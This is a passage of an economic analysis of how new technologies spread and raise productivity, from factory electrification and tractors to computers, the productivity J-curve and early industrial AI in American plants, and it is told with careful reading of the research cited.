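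The longer trend covers many more technologies but predicts some of them poorly. It would have predicted about 18 years for solar power (the actual mean was 56), 14 for electric cars (37) and 9 or 10 for 4G (2). If the 8-year estimate were off by similar ratios, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 years.

The trend also gives implausible results when extended separately for rich and poor countries. The two lines cross around 1980, and for an invention of 2022 they imply a lag of 10 years in advanced economies and 8 in developing ones. There is no obvious reason why poor countries would now generally get new technologies first. Extending Comin and Hobijn's own trend also gives an implausible result. Personal computers, invented in 1973, took 14 years to arrive, and if lags had kept falling by 4.3 years a decade from there, they would have reached zero for inventions of about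 2005. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the decline "cannot go on forever".

The measured lag also depends heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date mobile networks from their commercial launch, but solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs and electric cars from a General Motors prototype. WIPO's report puts the time from prototype to market for solar panels at 29 years, so counting from market launch would cut solar's 56-year lag roughly in half. If we dated AI the way Fink and colleagues date solar power, we might start with the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s, and AI would then have taken more than sixty years to arrive.

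More importantly, the lag covers only the time until a technology arrives. The internet's mean lag of 6 years, counted from 1983, puts its arrival in 1989, when it did very little for productivity and the World Wide Web had not yet opened to the public.

Comin and Mestieri's simulation assumes that the world's best technology began to improve ten times as fast in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine. Western growth then stays near its old rate until about 1830 and reaches its new rate of 2% a year only around 1900. Long adoption lags cause part of this delay. The rest comes from the time new technologies need to grow into a large share of output, and would remain even if every country adopted them immediately. A faster stream of AI inventions could shorten this second part, but the adoption lags can't be used to estimate by how much.

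### Which past technologies AI resembles

The general trend is a poor guide to individual technologies, so looking for similar ones may help more. Fink and colleagues measured how much the lag depends on the technology and how much on the country. Technology effects alone explain 58% of the variation, country effects alone explain 28%, and the two together explain 72%. The combined figure is less than the sum because the two effects overlap, as the countries with good records differ from one technology to another. Comin and Hobijn's draft had found much the same split, with 66% for technologies and 30% for countries.

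Age explains part of the technology effect, since newer inventions tend to arrive sooner. But electric cars and personal computers both date from 1973 in the working paper, and electric cars took 23 years longer. WIPO lists four influences on the speed of diffusion: the traits of the technology, information flows, absorptive capacity and government policy. For clean energy, it points to differences in modularity, capital cost, infrastructure and regulation.

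By these standards, AI is several technologies. A chatbot runs on phones, browsers and cables that people already have, so 4G is a reasonable comparison for its arrival. Robots that harvest fruit or rewire houses look more like tractors or electric cars, because each machine has to be built, sold, and maintained near the customer. The lag for robots need not be decades, but the 2-year lag of 4G is almost no evidence of how long it will be.

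An AI agent that handles insurance claims or writes discharge letters falls somewhere in between, and hybrid corn may be the best comparison. Griliches called it "an invention of a new method of innovating", because the general technique was useless to a farmer until a breeder had applied it to local conditions. A general AI model is more useful at first than that technique was, but someone still has to fit it to the insurer's rules and records, and suppliers will probably do this first for large firms in large markets. Hybrid seed reached the South late because the South was a poor market and its research stations started late, and AI agents could reach small firms and small language communities late for similar reasons. This kind of delay persists in genetically modified crops, which still need adapting to local soils, climates and pests. WIPO gives an average of 16.5 years from discovery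 to regulatory approval for these crops.

Country effects are smaller, but they can change a great deal over time. For technologies invented before 1950, Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often had longer lags than sub-Saharan Africa. For later technologies, their lags were about as short as those of rich OECD countries. Comin and Hobijn found that the four economies' very fast growth coincided with this catch-up, though the timing doesn't show which caused which.

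### ChatGPT in every country

According to WIPO's report, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch, about 25% a month later and roughly 20% after that. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had about 500 million unique users a month.

Generative AI has arrived extraordinarily fast, but WIPO's comparison with older technologies exaggerates the difference. A chart in the report puts generative AI's lag near zero, on the same scale as the lags for ships and telephones. The working paper behind the chart estimates when those older technologies arrived from the bend in years of usage data, and it contains no such estimate for generative AI. Having a few users in each country is a much easier test to meet. WIPO's *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*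 also misleadingly describes the lags, such as 117 years for steamships and 2 for 4G, as the time to "global adoption". They are average times to arrival, and a country can count as having a technology when very few of its people use it.

The conclusion about the first stage, however, hardly depends on the method. Anyone with an internet connection and permission to use ChatGPT could try it almost immediately, so the adoption lag could not get much shorter.

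There is much less evidence on how heavily people use the technology, though the traffic shares suggest a gap. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and had 20% of the traffic, so its traffic per person was nearly five times the world average. But this compares visits, and hours of use at work would be more informative.

If AI follows the pattern of the internet and the personal computer, it will reach poorer countries almost immediately, but they will use it far less than richer countries. Mobile networks are a reason to hope for heavier use, but almost anyone with a phone can benefit from a signal. To use an AI agent, an office needs digital records, reliable connections and staff who can check the agent's work. The same gap in use can open between two firms in one city. Similarly, many factories had electricity long before their owners rebuilt them around electric motors.

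## Rebuilding work around electricity and computers

Electric motors entered American factories in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In a 1990 article comparing the dynamo (electric generator) with the computer, the economic historian Paul David made this delay the best-known example of a technology whose gains were delayed by missing complements. A motor alone saved a factory very little. The large gains came when firms designed the building and the work around the motor, but for decades most firms had good reasons not to do this.

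### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traced the change through the reports of engineers who took part in it. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, and other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

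At first, manufacturers just replaced the engine with an electric motor. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Electricity let the mill use water power from a dam upriver, but the mill kept its shafts, belts and loom layout.

The next step was group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors this way in the early 1890s. A manager could shut down one workshop while the others kept running, or put a workshop in a wing that a long shaft could hardly have reached. Factories typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

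Unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine, often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as having groups of machines share motors. Each machine's motor had to meet that machine's peak load, whereas a shared motor had to meet only the average load of its group, plus a margin. But unit drive eliminated the overhead shafts, so manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without disturbing the rest, and run cranes overhead. Factories no longer needed several storeys clustered around an engine, or walls strong enough to hold up the shafting. They could spread out on one floor, where materials moved in a line instead of doubling back.

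In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised what manufacturers had reported about driving machinery with electric motors. Output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because these firms were pleased enough with their results to describe them to engineers. It would still have been far larger than the saving on coal.

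### The surge of the 1920s

At the end of the 1880s, electric motors provided well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). Devine gives the later shares, as well as the economist John Kendrick's productivity indexes.

| Year | Electric share of mechanical power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
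|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

For forty years, manufacturers added buildings and machinery faster than output grew, but output per unit of capital then rose by half in a decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in thirteen of the fourteen major industry groups, so a few industries can't explain the surge.

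Arithmetic explains some of the timing of the productivity surge. David points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it is more than half adopted. Suppose electric factories produce at 40% lower cost and spread along a logistic curve, as hybrid corn did. They spread fastest when their share is 50%. But average costs keep falling after that, so each further saving is a larger percentage of the remaining cost, and productivity growth peaks at a share of about 56%. A surge around the halfway point would therefore be unsurprising even if electric factories needed no reorganisation.

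But the arithmetic doesn't fit the decades before and after 1919. The electric share rose by 28 points in the first and 25 in the second, so in this example productivity would rise by about 14% in each. Output per hour actually rose by 12% in the first decade and 72% in the second. Either firms were using electricity differently in the 1920s or something else had changed.

Both are probably true. Nobody collected full statistics on how factories distributed their power, but Devine infers from textbooks, equipment and technical debates that unit drive became the most common method only after the war. Real hourly wages in industry were also 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because the war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. This gave firms a strong reason to save labour, however their machines were powered. David and Wright attribute the surge to the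 two developments together.

Their evidence for electricity's role is that the productivity of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. This is suggestive, but expanding industries also built more new plants, which would have been both electric and better in other ways. Records of individual factories could help separate these effects, but the manufacturing census manuscripts have not survived. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) fills part of the gap with state reports on North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926.

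### Why owners waited

David and Wright blame the slow start largely on the many older factories that still worked. Suppose an old steam factory makes a product for $80 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory would make it for $65, plus $20 per product to repay the cost of building the factory, or $85 in all. The owner of the old factory does better to keep it, because it is already paid for. A rival with no factory would build an electric one, because each product from a new steam factory would cost $100, including the cost of building it.

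In such an economy, most output can still come from the old design even when everyone agrees that the new one is better. Electric utilities found it easier to sell complete power systems to firms building new premises than to firms that already had their own generators. One shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

Factories that waited also got cheaper electricity. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and for 57% in 1919, generating the rest themselves. A factory that installed its own power station in 1905 might have done better to wait.

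It was also unclear what to build. Engineers argued over group drive and unit drive at their meetings from 1895 to 1904, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes. In his 1990 article, David stressed that people had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places. The country acquired enough architects and electrical engineers who knew how to design the new kind of plant only through that work. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering for them free of charge, which suggests that know-how was scarce enough to hold back sales.

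A country that started later could copy the result. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the decade, its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright think Britain avoided many of the pioneer's mistakes. But productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to only 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, well short of the American surge.

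### When the machine itself is not ready

Old buildings and scarce designers are missing complements, but falling electricity prices are a separate factor, because a factory owner in 1895 could not have got the cheap power of 1920 by reorganising. Economists may therefore blame missing complements for a delay that was partly due to an immature technology.

Devine's history gives this objection a good deal of support, because it shows that even the best-organised factory of 1895 could not have bought the equipment available in 1925. Before 1885, most electric motors had less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motors that followed were cheap and reliable, but they ran at a nearly fixed speed, and many machine tools needed several speeds. Toolmakers kept designing for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. The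 steam turbines that made utilities' power cheap became predominant only around 1917.

The difference between the two explanations matters for AI. If the delay comes from models that aren't good enough, a laboratory can end it for everyone by releasing a better one. But a better model may help only a little if hospitals lack procedures for using it.

If the machine is immature, even its best users should get disappointing results, but if organisation is the problem, some users should do very well with the same machine that fails others. American electrification is poor evidence for distinguishing between these two explanations, because motors, tools, power supply, factory design and wages all changed within a few decades. British industry doesn't help much either, because it got better equipment and proven designs at about the same time.

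The farm tractor is a clearer case of an immature technology. American firms sold tractors in the 1910s, yet fewer than a quarter of the country's farms had one in 1940. Daniel Gross's 2018 study, *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that although adoption was slow on average, it was quite rapid wherever the early machines were useful. They could plough and help to harvest wheat, but they could not easily weed between rows of growing corn, so a corn farmer who bought one still had to keep horses. Manufacturers, rather than farmers, removed this main obstacle in the mid-1920s by introducing general-purpose tractors that could do both kinds of work, and adoption then spread to the crops that the earlier machines had served badly.

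In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri modelled American farming from 1910 to 1960 on the assumption that farmers faced no obstacles to adopting tractors. Farmers in the model know what a tractor can do and buy one as soon as it pays. Adoption is still slow, for two reasons. Tractors improved gradually, so it made sense to wait for a better one. Tractors also mainly save labour, so they were worth less when farm wages were low, which was the case for much of the period before 1940. When wages rose sharply in the 1940s, tractors spread quickly.

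This shows that a slow S-curve is not by itself evidence of missing complements, though some may still have been missing. Models with and without obstacles can fit the same curve, and farmers who switched to tractors also had to find credit, buy new implements and learn to make repairs. Still, anyone who sees slow adoption should first check whether the product was good enough and whether the labour it saved was expensive.

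### The cotton mills of France

Mechanised cotton spinning offers better evidence for the other side, because researchers can compare mills that used broadly the same machines. Before mechanisation, French workers spun cotton at home. The new machines needed supervisors and a central source of power, such as water, so owners had to build mills and bring the workers to them. Several French firms sold the machines, and people across the country knew their main features, but hardly anyone knew how to lay out a mill or manage several hundred people inside it.

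Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, collected data on individual plants from French surveys of about 1800 and the 1840s. They used metalworking and paper milling as comparison industries. Both adopted new techniques, such as using coal instead of charcoal, in the same decades, but production in these industries had taken place in plants for centuries, and the new techniques could fit into the old arrangement.

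Productivity varied far more widely among cotton mills in 1806 than in 1840. The industry's productivity rose by 82% over those years, a little under 2% a year, after it had mechanised. Most of the increase came from the worst mills closing and better-run newcomers replacing them. Few of the worst mills improved. Productivity also rose in the comparison industries, by 68% in metalworking and 33% in paper, but there the good and bad plants improved together.

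A wide spread at the start might also mean that some owners were slow to master the machines. Juhász and her colleagues distinguish this from not knowing how to design a mill by comparing older and newer mills. The oldest mills should have done better if running the machines was the hard part, since they had the most practice, while latecomers should have done better if design was the hard part, since they could study other people's mistakes before building. In cotton's early period, the latecomers were more productive, even after an adjustment for their newer machinery. They had no such advantage in metalworking or paper, or in cotton by the 1840s.

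The second test uses the mill buildings. Early owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the proportions of the floor plan almost at random. Later mills used a much narrower range of designs. In the early years, mills near highly productive neighbours were also more productive, which fits the idea that owners learned by observing nearby mills, though good locations might also have attracted good owners. Juhász and colleagues report that the pattern holds under a range of controls, and it is absent from the comparison industries.

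Spinning machines did improve over the period, so part of the 82% is due to better technology, but technology is a much less plausible explanation for the failure of the early mills. Their owners learned by trial and error which designs didn't work, and often the only remedy was to abandon the building. An insurer that has organised its AI agents badly can change the procedure without altering its building, so trial and error could go considerably faster for AI used in offices, though a robot warehouse would be more like the mills.

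### Computers and the firms around them

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that it was too early to look. Computers provided about 0.6% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and 14% in 1990. He compared this to electricity's position in factories around 1900.

David also compared firms' use of computers to group drive. Many companies added personal computers to their existing mainframes and used the new machines partly as expensive terminals. Staff produced better-looking documents and more elaborate reports, but the flow of work between them changed little. David nevertheless warned against using the history of the dynamo to predict when computers would raise productivity. The productivity surge that followed electrification showed that a long wait could end well,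 but nothing guaranteed that the wait for computers would.

Differences between firms are more informative than the analogy with electricity. Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) matched records of the computers in roughly 300 large American firms, from 1987 to 1994, with a survey of how those firms organised work. The survey covered, among other things, how much firms relied on teams and how much control employees had over the pace and method of their work. Firms with more computers tended to be more decentralised in these ways and to have more skilled staff. Computers also contributed more to output in firms that combined them with these ways of working.

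The survey recorded each firm's organisation only once, in the mid-1990s, so it couldn't show what happened when a firm changed. Capable managers might also have bought more computers, trusted their staff and raised productivity in other ways. That would produce much the same correlation even if computers and teams did not make each other more productive.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003) studies changes over time in 527 large firms. Over one year, growth in a firm's stock of computers raised output by about as much as expected from their cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt interpret the larger figure as the combined return on computers and on slower investments in training and reorganisation, which the accounts mostly leave out. Errors in the yearly figures could explain some of the difference, because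 they distort short-run changes more than long-run ones, but with a gap of up to fivefold there could still be a substantial delayed effect.

The best test of the immature-technology explanation would be to give different managers the same computers. Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen came fairly close in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012). American productivity had accelerated after 1995, especially in industries that used computers heavily, while European productivity had not. European firms could buy the same computers and software, so Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen asked whether American-owned workplaces in Europe got more out of them.

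In a large sample of British workplaces, a given increase in computer capital was associated with a larger increase in productivity at workplaces owned by American multinationals than at those owned by other multinationals. Comparing multinationals with each other matters because companies that operate abroad are usually better run than purely domestic ones. The gap was concentrated in the same industries that had led the productivity acceleration in the United States.

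Takeovers made it possible to compare the same workplace under two owners. British workplaces got no unusual benefit from their computers before an American firm bought them, but they did afterwards. Workplaces bought by other multinationals got no unusual benefit after the sale. The American buyers may have chosen workplaces with hidden potential, but that would explain the result only if the potential was specific to computers and appeared only after the sale.

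A second dataset, of firms in several European countries, included a survey of management. Most of the American advantage with computers was associated with what Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen call people management: how firms hire, promote and reward staff, and how quickly they deal with poor performance. They calculate that these practices could account for about half of the American lead over Europe in labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2004. That estimate is a large extrapolation from foreign subsidiaries to whole economies, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the mechanism.

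The comparison also starts in 1995, when the technology had become much more useful for reorganising a company. David wrote in early 2000 that networked personal computers and internet software were recent developments, and were only then forcing firms to rethink who did what. Better management might have brought Europe's gains forward by several years, but it could not have brought America's forward to 1985, because even the best-run firm then would have been connecting its new personal computers to an old mainframe.

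## Unmeasured investment and the productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can dip and later rise in a J-curve even if firms never become less efficient, because official statistics miss much of what firms invest. If a team at an insurer spends a year designing a new claims procedure, statisticians count the team's hours as labour but do not count the procedure as output, as they would a new machine. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) turned this idea into a formula and used it to correct American productivity figures.

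### A redesign over six years

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each produce one unit of goods a year. It moves some of them to redesigning the work. Each worker-year of redesign adds 0.2 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Workers on the redesign | Gain from earlier redesign | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
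| 2 | 10 | 1 | 91 | 101 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 93 | 103 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 106 | 106 |

The firm always has 100 workers, so its measured productivity moves in line with its measured output, falling by 9% and then rising to 6% above where it started. But the firm is equally efficient throughout. In year 2 its workers produce 91 units of goods and ten worker-years of redesign. In year 6 it uses 100 workers plus the redesigned way of working, which is an input just as a machine would be. If statisticians counted the redesign as output when the firm made it and as an input when the firm used it, measured productivity would be the same every year.

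Even a good investment can take a long time to break even. By the end of year 3, this firm has given up 21 units of goods, and it does not make them up until the middle of year 8.

### The formula

Economists usually calculate growth in total factor productivity by taking output growth and subtracting the growth of inputs, each weighted by its share of income. Uncounted investment distorts this calculation in two opposite ways:

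- Output growth leaves out the growth of intangible investment, so productivity growth looks too low.
- Capital gets too small a weight, because some of its income comes from intangible capital that nobody recorded. Growth that capital should explain gets credited to productivity, which looks too high.

The two omissions have equal weight in the model, because anything added to the value of output must also be added to someone's income, in this case the owners of capital. The error is therefore that weight times the difference between two growth rates:

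True productivity growth − measured productivity growth = (m − 1) · s · (g_I − g_K)

Here, s is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the total capital stock. The multiplier m is the total value of the capital a firm gains per dollar of measured investment. If every dollar of software comes with nine dollars of training and redesign, m is 10.

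Suppose m is 10 and software investment is 2% of output. If software investment grows by 8% a year and the capital stock by 5%, measured productivity growth is too low by 9 × 0.02 × 3, or 0.54 percentage points. If growth in software investment then slows to 3% while the capital stock still grows by 5%, measured productivity growth is 0.36 points too high. If both grow at 5%, the error disappears, even though firms still make a lot of uncounted investment. The J-curve comes from changes in the pace of investment, so a technology that needs a lot of intangible capital can cause no J-curve once firms invest in it steadily.

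### Corrections for software, hardware and AI

Economists need a value for m to use the formula, but nobody observes uncounted investment directly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from share prices. They treat the excess of firms' market value over their recorded assets as the value of hidden assets that accompany research, if that excess is larger at firms with more research and development. In the first version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), they found that a dollar of research capital went with about two to three dollars of market value, compared with about one dollar for assets in general.

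Correcting for research made almost no difference to productivity, because American firms have invested in it at a steady pace for decades. The correction mattered more for computer hardware and software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked the firm-level data to estimate m for either, so they assumed a value of 10, based on an earlier estimate of about 12 for computer capital. With that assumption, correcting for software raised the productivity level at the start of 2017 from 138.6 to 163.9, a difference of 18.2%, and the gap was still widening. The gap for hardware was only 4.4%, and hardware investment had slowed enough that official figures were already overstating productivity growth, by about 0.2 points in 2016.

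The published version gives a smaller correction, putting productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 for hardware and software combined. Even that figure is uncertain. The earlier estimate of m, 12, has a standard error of 4, so it is compatible with values from about 4 to 20. Because the correction depends on m − 1, it could be anywhere from a third to twice as large as it is with an m of 10. Share prices are also an imperfect guide to useful assets, since investors will pay more for a firm that has a monopoly or whose prospects they overestimate.

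In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also consider whether uncounted investment in AI was already lowering measured growth. American output grew by 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, compared with 2.72% from 2000 to 2007. The difference of 0.55 percentage points is equivalent to $107 billion of 2017 output. Companies' measured investment in AI was $26 to $39 billion in 2016, so uncounted investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large to account for the gap. They consider this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent much less on AI.

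Even this overstates how much AI could explain, because a steady $107 billion of uncounted output would lower the measured level of output every year but reduce measured growth only in the first. To hide 0.55 percentage points of growth every year for seven years, uncounted investment would have had to rise by about $107 billion each year, reaching roughly $750 billion by 2017. That is about 19 to 29 times the measured investment in AI. Uncounted AI investment therefore can't explain the slow growth of the 2010s, though it could matter much more now that companies have greatly increased their spending on AI.

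### Investment or lost output

A firm could produce the same measured figures without making any unmeasured investment. Suppose the workers in the example stand idle, instead of redesigning anything, while engineers try to get a new production line running. Measured output still falls to 91, then rises to 106 once the line works, but in this case the fall is a real loss of output and the rise is a real gain in efficiency.

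Only a dip caused by idle machines, scrapped parts or botched orders is a full loss to society, because nobody gets anything in return. A firm that redesigns its work gives up some goods but gains an asset, and statistics that counted the asset would remove the dip. The two kinds of dip are hard to separate in practice, because operators also learn from a bad month on a new production line. The model does not separate them either, because its multiplier combines intangible assets with adjustment costs.

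If firms are mostly making uncounted investments, AI is already changing the economy more than weak productivity figures show, but if they are mostly losing output, the figures are about right. In both cases, customers have to wait for the extra goods and services.

One way to tell disruption from investment is to look inside the firms. Half-finished goods piling up on a factory floor suggest disruption, while training courses and planning meetings suggest investment.

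### AI in American factories before ChatGPT

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for a J-curve in individual factories and firms. They matched two Census Bureau surveys, which recorded AI use in 2017 and 2021, to production records.

The 2021 survey asked plants whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they had technologies such as machine vision. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI, based on about 28,500 responses. Few used it heavily. In the 2025 paper, about 43% of plant managers named cost as a reason for not adopting or delaying AI, 28% saw no use for it, and 12% said their plant lacked the expertise.

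Plants that used more AI produced more in total, but they tended to be larger and in different industries. When McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size and industry, the difference disappeared. When they also adjusted for management, plant age and capital equipment, the relationship turned negative. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. This estimate is about twice its standard error, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

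Struggling plants might have adopted AI to improve their performance, which would produce the same correlation. The companion paper provides some evidence against this, since a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its AI use. McElheran and colleagues also used the 2017 survey to compare about 55,000 firms with their own past, assuming that almost none of them used AI in 2012. By 2017, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2%. This comparison rules out permanent differences between firms as the explanation, but not other changes within a firm over the same years, such as a new manager who adopted AI and also made bad decisions.

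### What the 44% means

Another estimate in the same paper is far larger, implying that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use cuts productivity by about 44%. If that were the typical effect, it would be hard to explain why any factory keeps its AI systems.

Well-managed plants may both adopt AI and be productive for other reasons, which would hide any harm from AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore based their estimate on an instrumental variable, something that changes AI use but has no other connection to productivity. They used whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle.

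Plants that did not name this obstacle used 0.083 of a standard deviation more AI. They also produced about 6% less, after adjusting for workforce size and other characteristics. If AI caused the whole 6% gap, a full standard deviation of AI would have an effect about twelve times as large. The researchers work in logarithms, so this comes to a 54% loss of output per worker, not 72%. Adjusting for capital equipment as well gives the 44% loss of total factor productivity.

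The 44% productivity loss was calculated by scaling up a small difference, not observed directly in a group of factories. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13% to one of about 65%.

The 44% figure also applies only to marginal adopters, plants that used AI more heavily only because they happened to have the expertise. They make up about 3% of the sample. Compared with the average plant, they were 60% less likely to be highly digitalised and about half as likely to share a site with their company's headquarters. Plants with better data and a stronger reason to use AI would have hired the experts they needed, so the figure does not measure how they did.

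Scaling up also magnifies mistakes. If plants without the obstacle were 1% less productive for some unrelated reason, the final estimate would be wrong by about 12%. For example, a manager who has looked seriously into AI is more likely to notice which skills are missing, and may also run a better plant.

McElheran and colleagues tested whether expertise was connected to productivity in some way other than through AI use. They looked at workshops that make small custom orders and at firms with only one plant, two groups where having the expertise did not lead to more AI use. If there were another connection, the productivity gap should still appear in these groups. They found no significant gap in either, but the estimates are imprecise. Both confidence intervals include a gap of 6%, so the test could easily have missed another connection. There is decent evidence that early industrial AI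 lowered productivity at first, since three different methods gave that result. There is much less evidence that it lowered productivity by anything like 44%, even at marginal plants.

The same method suggests that plants lost some real output as well as investing in things that statisticians miss. AI use increased the stock of unfinished goods, which many American manufacturers work hard to keep low. Training alone would not normally cause such an increase. AI use also led plants to buy more robots and employ fewer people. However, these results share the weaknesses of the 44% figure, and they do not show how much of the loss came from disruption.

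### Older plants and abandoned routines

The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. In younger plants, AI's estimated effect on productivity was indistinguishable from zero.

Older plants that adopted AI also tended to abandon management practices that had worked. Fewer shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues cite a study of an American car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production. A camera that spots faulty doors could make the whiteboard seem unnecessary, but it would not show that the fault began when a supplier changed the hinges.

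*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) combines its results with earlier studies of how much such practices raise productivity, and estimates that the abandoned practices account for about half of the loss at older plants. In the Census Bureau's abstract for an April version of the paper, the share was about a third.

The later figures are compatible with the practices explaining a third of the lost productivity. Abandoning the practices would lower an older plant's productivity from 100 to about 68, and everything else would lower it from 68 to about 32. Measured in points, the practices account for 32 of the 68 lost, or about half. But the second fall is proportionally much larger, so in proportional terms the practices account for only about 35% of the decline. This is still a large share for a few routines that cost little to keep.

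This is almost the reverse of the process in the model. The plant had built up intangible capital in its routines over decades, and it destroyed part of that capital instead of adding to it. The loss is real, and better statistics would not remove it. It may also be easier to avoid than other adjustment costs, because a plant can install the cameras and keep the whiteboard.

### Who recovered

McElheran and colleagues followed the firms in the 2017 survey until 2021. Those that had used more AI grew faster. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8% over the four years, revenue by 0.5% and revenue per worker by 0.3%.

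Young firms gained most. The regression implies that labour productivity growth was about 2% higher for firms that had only just started, about 0.8% higher for ten-year-old firms and about 0.3% higher for 25-year-old ones. The paper's summary gives the 2% figure for younger plants in general.

Young firms had also largely avoided the initial loss. In the regressions for 2012 to 2017, AI use was associated with higher productivity at firms less than about 13 years old and lower productivity at older ones. The firms that gained most were therefore mostly ones that had not gone through a dip. A typical 25-year-old firm lost about 2% and then gained about 0.3%, so the data show, at best, the start of its recovery. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell when the net return becomes positive.

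The later gains also cover only surviving firms, because the growth figures exclude those that closed before 2021. Suppose ten firms of equal size adopt AI, two go bankrupt and the other eight grow by 5%. Measured growth would be 5%, but the ten firms together would have shrunk by 16%. Firms without AI also close, so the gains are overstated only if AI made failure more likely or drove the weakest adopters out of business. According to the paper, its long-run estimates are probably too favourable.

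This evidence predates generative AI. The systems in the surveys inspected parts, guided vehicles and predicted breakdowns, often in plants where changing one machine affects all the others. An office can try out a chatbot without stopping a production line, so the initial losses could be much smaller. But an office can also drop a useful routine. If an insurer gives its claims to an AI agent and cancels the weekly meeting where staff discuss odd cases, it may not realize for some time why the meeting was useful.

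### What would refute a J-curve

The J-curve theory can seem to explain any productivity trend, since low productivity can be taken as a sign that firms are investing and rising productivity as a sign that the investments are paying off. A useless technology would produce the same initial dip, because firms would spend money reorganising around it before they found out it didn't work.

But the formula limits how much growth a J-curve can hide. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth every year, uncounted investment has to rise by at least 1% of output every year. In an economy the size of America's in 2017, that is an increase of $195 billion each year, so after five years uncounted investment would be nearly $1 trillion a year higher than at the start. If a worker costs $100,000 a year, almost ten million more people would then be working full-time on training and redesign. Surveys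 of how employees spend their time would almost certainly show a change that large.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tested whether uncounted investment explains the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004, and found that it does not. In the 2018 version of their paper, measured growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. After correcting for uncounted investment, growth fell from 2.53% to 0.85%. The correction raised growth in both periods but made the slowdown larger, because uncounted investment had been growing rapidly in the 1990s too.

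That result assumes that m stayed constant. A higher m after 2004 would shrink the slowdown, and anyone free to choose a new m for each decade could explain away almost any disappointing figures. The theory is testable only if economists estimate m from other data, such as share prices or records of staff time, rather than from the productivity figures they want to explain.

With m fixed in this way, evidence that firms do little uncounted work to support AI, or that the amount is not growing, would count against a J-curve for AI. So would several years in which investment in AI grew no faster than the rest of the capital stock and productivity growth stayed at its old rate. By then the mismeasurement should have disappeared, and the earlier investments should be raising output.

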